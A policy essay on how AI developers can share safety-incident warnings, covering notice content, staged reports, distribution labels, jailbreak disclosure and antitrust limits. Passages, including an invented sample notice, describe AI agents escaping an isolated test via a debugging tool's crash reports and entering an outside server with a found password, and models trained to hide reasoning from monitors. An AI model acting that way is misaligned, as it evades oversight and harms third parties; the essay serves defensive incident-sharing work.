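A useful test for each fact in a draft is whether it would change how a recipient protects itself. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the safety body that US nuclear operators set up for themselves, describes a power station that found scratches on a cylinder of an emergency diesel generator. The damage could have stopped the generator from working, and other stations then inspected their own generators before any failed. They needed to know the part, the damage and where to look, but not what the first station charged for electricity, which INPO's members keep private.

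The table applies the same test to AI.

| Content | Does a rival need it? | Limit or exception |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard | Yes: what happened and what harm could follow | Leave out how well the model performed |
| Affected tools | Yes: product, version and settings | Tell the supplier first if attackers could use the flaw |
| Signs to look for | Yes: log entries, network addresses, patterns of behaviour | Remove customers' data |
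| Remedy | Yes, even a temporary one | Offer a cruder remedy if the best one relies on a secret technique |
| Model design | Usually not | Include a feature that causes the hazard if others use it too |
| Training data | Usually not | Name a public dataset if someone has tampered with it |
| Capability scores | Usually not | Give a rough threshold if weaker models are safe |
| Customers | No | Contact affected customers separately |
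| Release plans | No | Give the date of a fix, but not of the next model |

Deciding how much of a model's reasoning to share is harder. After the Hugging Face breach, industry figures wanted to know how OpenAI's model had rationalised its behaviour. A short description would help them search their own logs for similar reasoning, but long extracts could help a rival train its own model. The sender should therefore describe the pattern of reasoning and withhold the full text.

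### When the hazard is the secret

Shoker and colleagues note that a company can describe what a model can do without revealing research details that would let others copy it. But some findings reveal a new capability however carefully the sender words them, and just knowing that something is possible can be valuable. For example, rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere prompted OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem.

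The amount a notice reveals depends on how much likelier the event is at an advanced developer than at an ordinary one. Suppose rivals think there is a 30% chance that a developer has a much stronger unreleased model. With such a model, it has a 50% chance each quarter of finding that the model can break into well-defended networks. Without one, the chance is 10%. (All these figures are invented.) If the developer reports this finding, the rivals' estimate should rise to

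(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 68%.

Suppose the developer instead reports only that an agent left its test environment, and the chance of that is 60% with the stronger model and 40% without it. The estimate then rises only to 39%. The sender can therefore hide a lot by reporting the safeguard that failed instead of the skill that defeated it. But rivals may then fix the safeguard without realising how capable an attacker they need to stop.

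Describing a hazard can also reveal the method that caused it. For example, a developer might discover that a new training technique teaches models to hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Naming the technique would reveal the secret, but the developer could share a test for hidden reasoning that any company can run, however it trains its models. If two companies tell an intermediary that the same technique caused the problem, the intermediary can put them in touch, since both already know the technique.

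Sometimes neither approach works, because rivals cannot protect themselves without learning the secret. If the danger is imminent and severe, the developer should reveal the secret. Otherwise it could wait until it releases the model, or tell only a government testing institute in the meantime. Many developers would probably wait even when they should not, so the trigger clause sets a deadline for reporting hazardous capabilities.

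### Sending the warning in stages

A developer can report the hazard, its signs and a temporary remedy at once, then the cause and a permanent fix when it knows them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* suggests that phased reports may suit severe AI incidents. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines that assume a finished investigation produce unreliable reports or put unrealistic burdens on the sender. Phased reports also give the sender time to check sensitive details before releasing them.

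The early notice may be wrong, and rivals may waste time on it, or search in the wrong place and conclude that they are safe. The sender should therefore mark guesses as guesses. The sender may also lose interest in writing the second notice once its own problem is over, so the first should give a date for the second. Several harmless notices may reveal a secret when someone reads them together, so whoever approves each new notice should reread the earlier ones first.

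### Removing the sender's name

NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation began after a pilots' warning at one airline did not reach another. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood air traffic control and narrowly missed a mountain on the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington. The pilots told their company, but there was no system for telling other airlines. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 had the same misunderstanding and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board, according to NASA (2021). According to AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners, the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), said it had not known what to do with United's information.

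The system opened in April 1976, and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how it works. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and an analyst may call the sender with questions. NASA then returns the part of the form with the sender's name as proof of submission and removes all other identifying details, including company names. It adds the reports it selects for full analysis to a public database and destroys the originals.

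NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023. From the start of its reporting system through the end of that year, it sent 7,436 safety alerts, or about one for every 278 reports received over that whole period. An AI intermediary should likewise expect most reports to be useful mainly for spotting patterns.

Pilots have a strong personal reason to take part. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or licence suspension on four conditions:

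- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation or of learning about it.

A separate regulation bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes, according to NASA (2016). Wei and Heim also credit the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design.

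AI developers could adopt aviation's practice of sending reports to an independent recipient, but they cannot grant each other immunity from regulators. Removing names would protect developers less than it protects pilots, because a report is much easier to trace within a group of six developers than among many thousands of pilots. For less urgent reports, the recipient could wait until several companies describe similar problems and then publish one combined account.

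An intermediary can run short of staff. Linda Connell, who directed NASA's system until early 2018, told InvestigateWest that its funding had been flat since 1997 and that the team fully processed only 20% of reports. An intermediary also depends on others to act. NASA has no power to correct a hazard, and some companies left the railway version of its system because they thought it ineffective.

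### Limiting who may pass it on

Companies that share warnings about cyberattacks can control where a message goes by marking it with a colour from the Traffic Light Protocol. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains this set of labels, and industry sharing centres use it too. For example, RH-ISAC, the centre for retailers and hotels, sets out its rules in its *Data Handling Policy*.

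| Label | Who may see the message | Possible use for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the people in the original exchange | Working details of a dangerous method |
| Amber+strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Most incident notices |
| Amber | Also clients of the recipient who need to know | A flaw in a tool that clients use |
| Green | The wider professional community | General lessons |
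| Clear | Anyone | Public advisories |

The label amber+strict dates only from August 2022, according to the *TLP 2.0 User Guide* (2023) from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Amber alone allows recipients to warn their clients, which FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines as those who receive cybersecurity services from them. Most AI developers would have few such clients. But Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell security services to a great many companies, so an amber notice to the Frontier Model Forum's members could spread widely.

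The labels probably make sharing easier because a company can choose how widely each message may be shared. But a label is only an instruction, and a recipient can still forward the message. A label can also be too strict. An engineer who receives a red message is not allowed to show it to the colleagues who would have to search the logs. RH-ISAC advises people to share red information verbally or in person in most circumstances, which leaves fewer copies but would be slow in an emergency that involves several companies.

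A sender can often protect trade secrets by splitting the warning. The signs and the remedy can go out under amber+strict, and the sensitive details can go under red to one specialist at each company.

### Promising not to exploit a report

A recipient that keeps a warning confidential can still use it against the sender. Its sales staff might hint to customers that the sender's models are unsafe, or its lawyers might use the warning in court. INPO's members agree not to use its information for competitive advantage and to keep its documents out of litigation.

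US nuclear operators founded INPO in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. It now has 22 members, a budget of about $110 million and about 375 staff, some on loan from the industry, according to INPO's account of itself in a national safety report from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. Teams that include engineers from other companies inspect each plant about every two years. INPO scores the plant from 1 to 5 and gives the result to the company's chief executive.

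Members must also report their operating experience. In 2007 they were submitting more than 2,000 entries a year, usually within 50 days of the event. That would be too slow for an AI agent loose on the internet, but INPO had a separate channel for unusual events. It let a station inform everyone at once, so its staff did not have to answer the same question from each company.

Claims Journal (2010) attributes INPO's success to the involvement of chief executives and to peer reviews that are harsh but private. US reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% by the late 2000s. Other things also changed after the accident, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

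Operators had several reasons to accept such intrusive inspections. Camacho (2026) explains in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that they believed one accident could ruin the whole industry. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so safer plants also save money. Insurers add pressure because INPO's evaluations affect members' premiums, and a company that lost its membership would have trouble getting insurance.

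The operators also had an advantage over AI developers, because most US electricity companies did not compete for customers in 1979. Encouragingly, they have kept sharing since competition arrived in some areas. But in April 2026 only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers, and a former regulator told Camacho that newcomers tend to see it as red tape. In July, TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to join INPO itself, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026).

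AI developers could make the same promise as INPO's members, and part of it would be fairly easy to enforce, because a company would see if a rival quoted its notice in an advertisement. But the promise could not stop managers from quietly changing their research plans, and a court could still order a company to hand over the notice. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept the reports out of court. Wei and Heim also warn that companies may keep fewer records if they expect opponents to use them.

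Governments can restrict sharing too. INPO runs a regional centre for the world association of nuclear operators, and its members include two Chinese companies. But US export controls have reduced what INPO gives the association. An AI developer might similarly need legal advice before sending technical details abroad.

### Warnings that teach misuse

A notice about a jailbreak can help an attacker, because anyone who has the working prompt can use it, while a notice that an agent has escaped rarely helps much. Wei and Heim similarly consider it critical to share information about safety hazards but note that sharing security vulnerabilities, and perhaps examples of misuse, carries risks.

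The details should go to the people who can reduce the danger. If the flaw affects only one company's model, only that company needs them. If other companies' models may have the same flaw, the finder can often test the public ones itself and contact only the companies whose models fail. This avoids sending a working attack to companies that do not need it. However, the finder cannot test a rival's unreleased models.

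Prompts that extract instructions for a biological weapon may be too dangerous to share even with every company on a trusted list. The finder could name the general subject and the failed safeguard in its notice, and give the prompts to one biosecurity specialist at each affected developer. A government testing institute could hold all the prompts, run them on other companies' models and tell each company whether its model passed. Smaller developers would then get some protection without receiving the prompts.

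Shoker and colleagues distinguish new dangerous capabilities from large-scale misuse, such as using models to produce spam or disinformation. Developers can usually share more about misuse. A list of the accounts and network addresses behind a spam campaign helps other companies block it and reveals little to outsiders, though it may contain personal data.

Models with published weights are harder to protect because their developer cannot repair copies already downloaded. A jailbreak may therefore remain useful to attackers indefinitely. The finder should still tell the developer, so it can improve its next model, and the platforms that host the current model, so they can filter requests. But the finder should not assume that the details will become safe to publish after a few months, as they might for an ordinary software flaw.

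### A sample notice

In this invented incident, Developer A runs a coding test in an environment with no internet access. Its AI agents discover that Tool X, a debugging program, sends crash reports to an outside server, and they use this to get out. The developer sends its first notice directly to the other parties 50 minutes after discovering the problem.

> **First notice, 3 March, 15:05 UTC (Level 1, Amber+strict).** Developer A's incident desk reports that AI agents in an isolated test reached the internet and that at least one entered an outside organisation's server. Some agents may still be active on outside systems. The incident began on or before 2 March and was discovered on 3 March at 14:15 UTC. We suspect the crash-report function in Tool X but have not confirmed this. Recipients should immediately block crash reports from leaving test environments and look for crash reports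 that contain web addresses. We are also sending this notice to the outside organisation and the supplier of Tool X. We will send the next update on 3 March at 21:00 UTC, and the incident desk is open at all hours on [telephone number]. This notice is for safety and security use only and is not an admission of fault.

A week later the developer knows much more.

> **One-week notice: 10 March, 15:00 UTC**
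>
> - **From:** Developer A's incident desk [telephone number]
> - **Handling:** Amber+strict until 24 March, then green. For safety and security use only.
> - **Status:** Level 2. The last agent stopped on 3 March at 17:40 UTC.
> - **Dates:** Began 1 March, discovered 3 March.
> - **Event:** Several agents reached the internet. One found a password in public code and used it to enter the server. It read files but changed nothing.
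> - **Cause:** The Tool X server opens any web address in a crash report and sends back the page.
> - **Affected versions:** 4.0 to 4.2 with default settings. Version 4.3 fixes the flaw.
> - **Look for:** Web addresses in crash reports, including addresses split across several reports (not mentioned in the first notice).
> - **Do now:** Install version 4.3. Search logs back to the installation of version 4.0. Replace any passwords stored on test machines.
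> - **Who is at risk:** Developer A reproduced the escape with a model already on sale.
> - **Withheld:** The original model's identity and scores, the agents' exact messages, and the outside organisation's name.
> - **Reply:** By 17 March, if you find similar activity.
> - This notice is not an admission of fault.

The table explains what each line is for and what the developer leaves out.

| Line | Purpose | Omission |
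|---|---|---|
| From | Recipients may have urgent questions, so anonymity would cost too much | Names of the engineers involved |
| Handling | Staff can search logs without telling clients; after two weeks the wider community can learn from the case | None |
| Status | Recipients can see how urgent the notice is | What the developer did to stop the agents |
| Dates | Recipients know how far back to search, and can see how long discovery took | The test's schedule, which might hint at a release date |
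| Event | Recipients can recognise a similar case | The task, the number of agents and the model's success rate |
| Cause | Recipients can check the same route, even before the developer is certain | The layout of the developer's own systems |
| Affected versions | Recipients can tell whether they have the flaw | Other software that the developer uses |
| Look for | Engineers can start a search at once; the later notice corrects a gap | The agents' exact messages, which an attacker could copy |
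| Do now | Recipients can limit the danger before they understand it | The developer's private monitoring methods |
| Other recipients | Nobody needs to contact the victim or the supplier again | The victim's name |
| Who is at risk | Rivals cannot assume that only an unusually strong model would escape | Which model the developer was testing |
| Withheld | Recipients know what to ask for if they need more | Reasons for withholding each item |
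| Next update and Reply | Each side has a deadline | None |
| Final sentence | The sender's lawyers have less reason to delay the notice | Any discussion of blame |

The first notice doesn't say who is at risk because the developer has not yet repeated the test. In the second notice, the line saying who is at risk is the most sensitive. If only the unreleased model could escape, the developer might prefer to omit that line, but rivals used to seeing it would notice its absence and guess at the reason. The agreement should therefore make the line optional, and companies should sometimes omit it even when they have nothing to hide.

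## Staying within antitrust law

US antitrust law probably permits most warnings between AI developers, but an agreement to slow down together could be illegal no matter how good the reasons are. Many useful exchanges fall between these two cases, and the government has published little to help companies judge them.

### What Section 1 prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the law only to unreasonable restraints. They treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, which means the court won't consider the reasons for them. These are mainly agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up a market or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

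Section 1 applies only to agreements. If a developer pauses its own work without any understanding with its rivals, Felstead sees little legal risk. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs need more than the fact that competitors behaved alike. But an agreement does not have to be written or formal, and a court can infer one from messages and conduct.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce antitrust law. State attorneys general and private parties can also sue, and private parties bring most of the cases. A private plaintiff who wins receives three times the actual loss. Suppose four developers have 10 million subscribers who each pay $240 a year, and an illegal agreement makes the subscriptions worth 5% less for one year. The subscribers would lose $120 million. If they sued and won, the court would award them $360 million,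 and any one of the four developers could have to pay all of it.

### How courts treat exchanges of information

Exchanging information is not illegal in itself. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), which concerned manufacturers that checked prices with each other, the Supreme Court noted that such exchanges can sometimes make markets work better. Courts now generally judge exchanges under the rule of reason, considering how detailed the information is, whether it concerns the past or the future, and how many firms compete in the market.

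Few companies compete in frontier AI, so courts would look closely at any exchange of information about their plans. Felstead warns that sharing future prices, product strategies or customer data can help rivals coordinate even if they never agree to. A company can also learn such things indirectly. For example, engineers who test a rival's unreleased model for safety may be able to guess when it will go on sale.

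### Why safety is a weak defence

The main obstacle to a safety defence is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from bidding against each other on price, and the society argued that such bidding would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had decided that competition is good for the public. Under this ruling, a court can't exempt an industry because its members think competition there is too dangerous.

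Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, expects courts to be reluctant to accept safety as a justification for an AI pause. He allows that frontier AI might be different, since the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are neither buyers nor sellers. Courts also sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to arrangements they have little experience with. A court that did so here would judge the pause under the rule of reason, but the companies would still have to show that it benefits competition.

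The case is less of a threat to an incidents agreement. A company has to justify an agreement only if the agreement restrains competition, as the ban on bidding plainly did. Two developers that tell each other how to detect a break-in can still compete on price, quality and release dates. They can also argue that the exchange makes their products more secure, and courts do count better products as a benefit.

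### The EU rule

The EU's equivalent, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, bans agreements and "concerted practices" that have the object or effect of restricting competition. It can apply to American companies that sell in Europe. The EU's courts are stricter than American ones about exchanges of plans. A single meeting can be enough to break the law, and the courts presume that a company that stays in the market used what it learned at the meeting. An agreement that restricts competition is still lawful if it produces real benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. A 2023 regulation exempts some joint research and development, but it may not cover incident notices. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

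### Official guidance and its gaps

**The 2000 guidelines.** For 24 years, the Justice Department and the FTC had guidelines on how they would judge collaborations between competitors. The guidelines included "safety zones" for collaborators with a combined market share of no more than 20%, and for joint research if at least three independent research efforts could take its place. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they were out of date.

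Just Security argues that the withdrawal added to the uncertainty. But the safety zones would hardly have helped an agreement among the leading developers, who have far more than 20% of the market. The guidelines' general method was more useful because it called for a rule-of-reason analysis of restrictions that were reasonably necessary for a productive joint project.

**The 2026 inquiry.** On 23 February 2026 the two agencies asked for public comments on new guidance, according to a comment published by the Mercatus Center. Several respondents, including RAND, asked the agencies to address AI safety. No new guidelines appear to have followed. According to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in April that he wanted the United States to be an AI giant without companies "running afoul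 of information-sharing and collaboration", but this statement did not specify what companies may share.

Cybersecurity once had the same problem. In 2014 the agencies found that some companies hesitated to share information about threats because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. They responded with a joint statement that antitrust should not be a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing of this kind. Doubts remained, so Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015. The act exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange "cyber threat indicators" or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes, but it does not protect exchanges about prices or future competitive plans.

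The exemption fits some AI incidents well. For example, an AI agent that breaks into a company's servers leaves behind network addresses much like those a human hacker would. A finding that a model can help design a pathogen is much harder to fit under the exemption. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the law already covers certain research shared between developers, but Just Security maintains that the law does not cover the current risks from AI.

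Congress wrote the 2015 law to expire after ten years. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and in November Congress revived it only until the end of January 2026. Any protection since then depends on further extensions. It is unclear whether the law is in force in December 2026, so companies should check before they rely on it.

**The research joint-venture law.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures. If the parties notify the agencies, a plaintiff can recover only the actual loss, so the $360 million award in the example above would fall to $120 million. The law defines joint ventures to include the "collection, exchange, and analysis of research or production information". The definition excludes most exchanges of information about prices, costs or sales, and agreements that restrict the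 supply of a product.

According to Just Security, this law is unlikely to help AI developers much, because fast-moving research rarely involves formal contracts. That objection is fair when an engineer wants to call a counterpart about a new jailbreak. But an incidents agreement would be a formal contract, so its parties could notify the agencies once, within 90 days of signing, and then use the channel for years. A court might still decide that incident notices are not research information.

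**Review letters.** A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would sue over it. The department may say that it has no present intention to sue, say that it will sue, or decline to answer. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. These procedures often take months, which is too slow for an incident but acceptable for an agreement companies have not yet signed. Felstead suggests that developers may have avoided asking because a refusal to answer would leave them more exposed than before. Even a favourable letter doesn't bind the department in future or stop anyone else from suing.

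### Five exchanges ranked by risk

No US court appears to have ruled on an exchange of safety information between AI developers, so this ranking is a judgement based on general antitrust rules. The risk rises from top to bottom.

| Exchange | Likely treatment | Main legal concern | Safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in shared software | Rule of reason, or exempt under the 2015 law if it is in force | A joint refusal to buy from the supplier | Describe the flaw and the fix, and tell the supplier |
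| Test results on released models | Rule of reason | An agreement not to compete on safety | Let each company publish and advertise as it likes |
| Unreleased capabilities and dates | Rule of reason, with close scrutiny | Rivals adjust their prices or releases | Omit dates, and describe capabilities through an intermediary |
| An agreed delay until a fix | Possibly illegal per se | Customers cannot buy a product they would otherwise have had | Let each company decide alone whether to wait |
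| A joint slowdown | Probably illegal per se | The whole industry offers less | Ask for legislation |

**Reporting a flaw in shared software** reveals almost nothing about the reporting company's business. If two developers use the same debugging program, either can warn the other that the program leaks data without disclosing any plans. The companies would create an antitrust problem only if they also agreed to stop buying from the supplier.

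**Test results on released models** are also fairly safe to share, because a rival could usually pay for access to the model and run the test itself. OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of their 2025 tests on each other's models, which made it harder to accuse them of a secret arrangement. Promising not to mention the results in their advertising would have been riskier, since customers benefit when companies compete on safety.

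A notice that describes an unreleased capability should leave out the release date. The capability may be essential to the warning. For example, other companies may need to know that a model can escape a certain kind of test environment. The date rarely helps anyone prevent an accident, but it could help a rival decide how long it can put off a price cut.

The commercial effect of such a notice is hard to predict. In Ding's model of safety warnings, news that a competitor is ahead can make a rival speed up. That would be bad for safety but would not normally concern an antitrust regulator, because the companies would be competing harder. But the same news could lead another rival to give up on a product. Private exchanges about future products between a handful of companies look suspicious in any case, so the duty to report new hazardous capabilities is the riskiest part of the sample trigger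 clause. Sending these reports through an intermediary and describing the capability in general terms reduces both the legal risk and the risk to trade secrets.

**An agreed delay until a fix** limits what customers can buy, even if it lasts only a few weeks. Suppose two developers learn that the same jailbreak works on both of their next models, and each promises not to release its model until both have fixed the flaw. The short duration and the link to a specific flaw would help them argue for the rule of reason, but they would still have to overcome *Professional Engineers*.

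The two companies could more safely agree not to publish details of the jailbreak until both have a fix, as software companies routinely do with security flaws. This keeps the information from attackers while leaving each company free to release its model. But the arrangement would be harder to defend if they hid the flaw from customers for longer than the fix required.

A joint slowdown would be the most obvious restriction on output. Companies could try to defend it as a novel response to an extraordinary danger, but few lawyers would advise relying on that argument.

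### Where a warning becomes a limit on output

Felstead describes a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and notify the others, who would then pause work on similar models until everyone had adequate safeguards. The first developer's pause is its own decision, and its notice is an exchange of information. The arrangement becomes an agreement to limit output when the other developers promise in advance to pause too.

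The legal risk of that promise is low if each developer is free to ignore the notice and high if they sign a contract to pause. An intermediate option is for each developer to sign a separate contract with the same outside auditor, who tells all of them when to pause. This is easier to defend because the auditor is independent and applies objective tests, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. Companies that pause because a law requires it have not conspired.

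Felstead points out that the features that make a pause effective, including commitments, duties to notify, verification and consequences for breaking the rules, also help to prove an illegal agreement. An incidents agreement has some of the same features, so a plaintiff might claim that it conceals a pause. Suppose Developer A sends a notice on Monday, and Developers B and C both postpone their next models on Wednesday. B and C may simply have found the same flaw. Similar behaviour alone was not enough in *Twombly*, but here a plaintiff could also point to a private channel and a message.

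The best protection is for B and C to decide separately and record their own reasons. They can propose a technical remedy, such as "install version 4.3", but should not offer to restrict output, as in "we will hold our release if you hold yours". A sender should not volunteer that it has delayed a model, because the recipient might take this as an invitation to do the same, but it can usually say that the affected model is not available to the public.

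Rules of conduct need similar care. A promise to check a test environment for internet connections may delay a test by a day, but it leaves every company free to build and sell what it likes, so courts would probably treat it as an ordinary technical standard. A promise not to train models above a certain capability would limit output directly and go beyond the purpose of an incidents agreement.

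Restricting membership also creates risk. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court upheld a ruling against a news agency whose members could keep their own competitors out. If a warning channel became important for running AI models safely, an excluded rival might make a similar complaint. The agreement should therefore set objective conditions for joining, such as adequate security.

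A drafter could put most of these points into a short clause:

> Each party decides alone whether and when to develop, release, delay, price or withdraw a product. Parties may recommend technical remedies to each other, but they may not ask for, offer or discuss commercial responses. Notices may not include prices, costs, customer terms or release dates. A party may describe an unreleased capability only if others need the description to protect against the hazard, and it must send the description through the intermediary unless serious harm is imminent. Only safety, security and legal staff may read the notices. They may tell managers about a hazard and its remedy, but not who sent the notice or what it revealed about the sender's products. Each party keeps a copy of every message and a record of its reasons for any release decision that follows a notice.

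The third paragraph leaves managers with enough information to decide whether their own model is safe to release. A plaintiff could use the records as evidence, but a company without written records would find it harder to show that it made its own decision.

### The dispute of 2026

Antitrust became a public issue for AI developers when Anthropic began calling for a slowdown. In an essay before the end of June, it said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for industry-wide cooperation to slow development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

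#### The lawsuit

Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued the four companies in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country, and allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve their models more slowly than competition would have required, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the plaintiffs are from Florida and California and base their claim on an agreement made in public.

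The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that it is dangerous to leave AI safety to private agreements between powerful companies.

The plaintiffs may have trouble proving an agreement. Four executives can support the same idea in public without promising each other anything, and *Twombly* requires more than similar behaviour. Private messages, however, could reveal commitments that the public statements did not mention. The plaintiffs also have to show that the alleged agreement harmed subscribers, which would be difficult if the companies did not slow down.

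*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reported on 3 October that the court had not certified a class, so the four plaintiffs could not yet represent other subscribers. No ruling on the claims appears to have followed. The suit concerns a slowdown, not the exchange of warnings, so even a victory for the plaintiffs would not make an incidents agreement illegal. But the suit shows how quickly private plaintiffs can respond to any sign of cooperation.

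#### The request for an exemption

In the September essay, Amodei wrote that the government would not have to take part in the companies' discussions, but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work.

The companies' later request may have been broader. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration dismissed it as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also questioned whether companies were sincere in asking for more regulation while seeking permission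 to agree on limits themselves. Ferguson had voted against withdrawing the 2000 guidelines, so his scepticism may not extend to ordinary guidance on safety cooperation.

Some members of Congress had begun work on an exemption before the September dispute. On 23 July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two members of the House introduced the bipartisan Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). No exemption for AI safety appears to have become law by early December.

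### How much the law deters cooperation

Felstead accepts that most safety cooperation might survive a legal challenge, but argues that uncertainty alone can prevent it. A company's lawyers must consider the cost of years in court, triple damages and possible further lawsuits by states and customers. The companies would bear all these costs, while most of the benefit of a safer industry would go to other people. A 2014 government finding supports this argument. Cybersecurity companies had held back from sharing information, even though the agencies considered such sharing legitimate.

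Other lawyers think existing law leaves enough room for cooperation. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, with several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published antitrust experts' views on cooperation to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One suggested that a standard-setting organisation could work within existing law. Another, citing *Professional Engineers*, objected to letting agencies weigh safety against competition at all, because companies could then ask them to weigh any other social goal.

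*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the request for an exemption a "ruse". Critics have reason to be suspicious, because a joint slowdown would suit companies that are already ahead, and the public could not easily tell whether the companies slowed down for safety or for profit. One of the Chamber's experts pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In 1969, for example, the Justice Department sued the main US carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint agreement on pollution controls to delay installing them. The carmakers settled without admitting the allegation.

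The critics are more convincing about slowdowns than about warnings. It is hard to see how a company would profit from telling its rivals that a debugging program leaks data. Felstead himself supports only a narrow exemption, with conditions against abuse.

But antitrust law is also a convenient excuse for silence. It does not readily explain why OpenAI apparently did not tell its rivals before its July announcement that models had escaped a test environment. That news contained very little competitively sensitive information, and OpenAI could already have shared it through the Frontier Model Forum. The law probably deters work on unreleased models and joint action against copying much more than it deters simple warnings.

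### Comparing the remedies

The table compares ways of reducing the legal risk. None of them would be necessary for every warning.

| Remedy | Warnings | Agreed delays | Effect on private lawsuits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Could cover them | Might explain when the rule of reason applies | None directly, though courts may find it persuasive | A later administration can withdraw it |
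| Review letter | Could cover a specific agreement | Approval unlikely | None | Often takes months |
| Notice under the joint-venture law | Probably covered | Excluded | Limits damages to the actual loss | Requires a contract |
| The July 2026 bill | Covered for listed risks | Covered after notice to the Justice Department | Gives companies a defence | Congress has to pass it |
| Defense Production Act | Possibly covered | Possibly covered | Gives companies a defence | Needs the federal government to organise it |
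| Government-run intermediary | Could cover them | Not covered without a law | Reduces the risk but gives no immunity | Slower, and needs expert staff |
| A legal duty to warn or pause | Covered if required | Covered if required | Largely removes the risk | Needs new law |

**Guidance** from the agencies would be the simplest first step. They could list examples, much like the five exchanges above, and say which ones they do not intend to challenge. But guidance would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, and neither would the waiver that Amodei requested if it came only from an agency. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by pointing to officials who had known of it and tacitly approved, because only Congress could have given them immunity.

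According to Just Security, the July 2026 bill would provide that immunity for six kinds of risk. These include help with biological or cyber weapons, serious risks to critical infrastructure, large reductions in people's ability to oversee or switch off AI, and theft of models by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address one of the six risks, and it would need internal controls on how staff use what they learn. The article is by people who advised the bill's sponsors and support the bill, so their confidence that companies could hardly abuse it deserves some caution.

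The bill's main political weakness is that it protects agreed delays as well as warnings, and the administration and other critics object most to delays. Congress could pass only the protection for sharing information and leave delays for later. An earlier draft from the Law Reform Institute came closer to this, since its exemption covered "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk". Companies might still argue over what counts as assistance, so a narrow law should say that the term excludes agreements about when to release a product.

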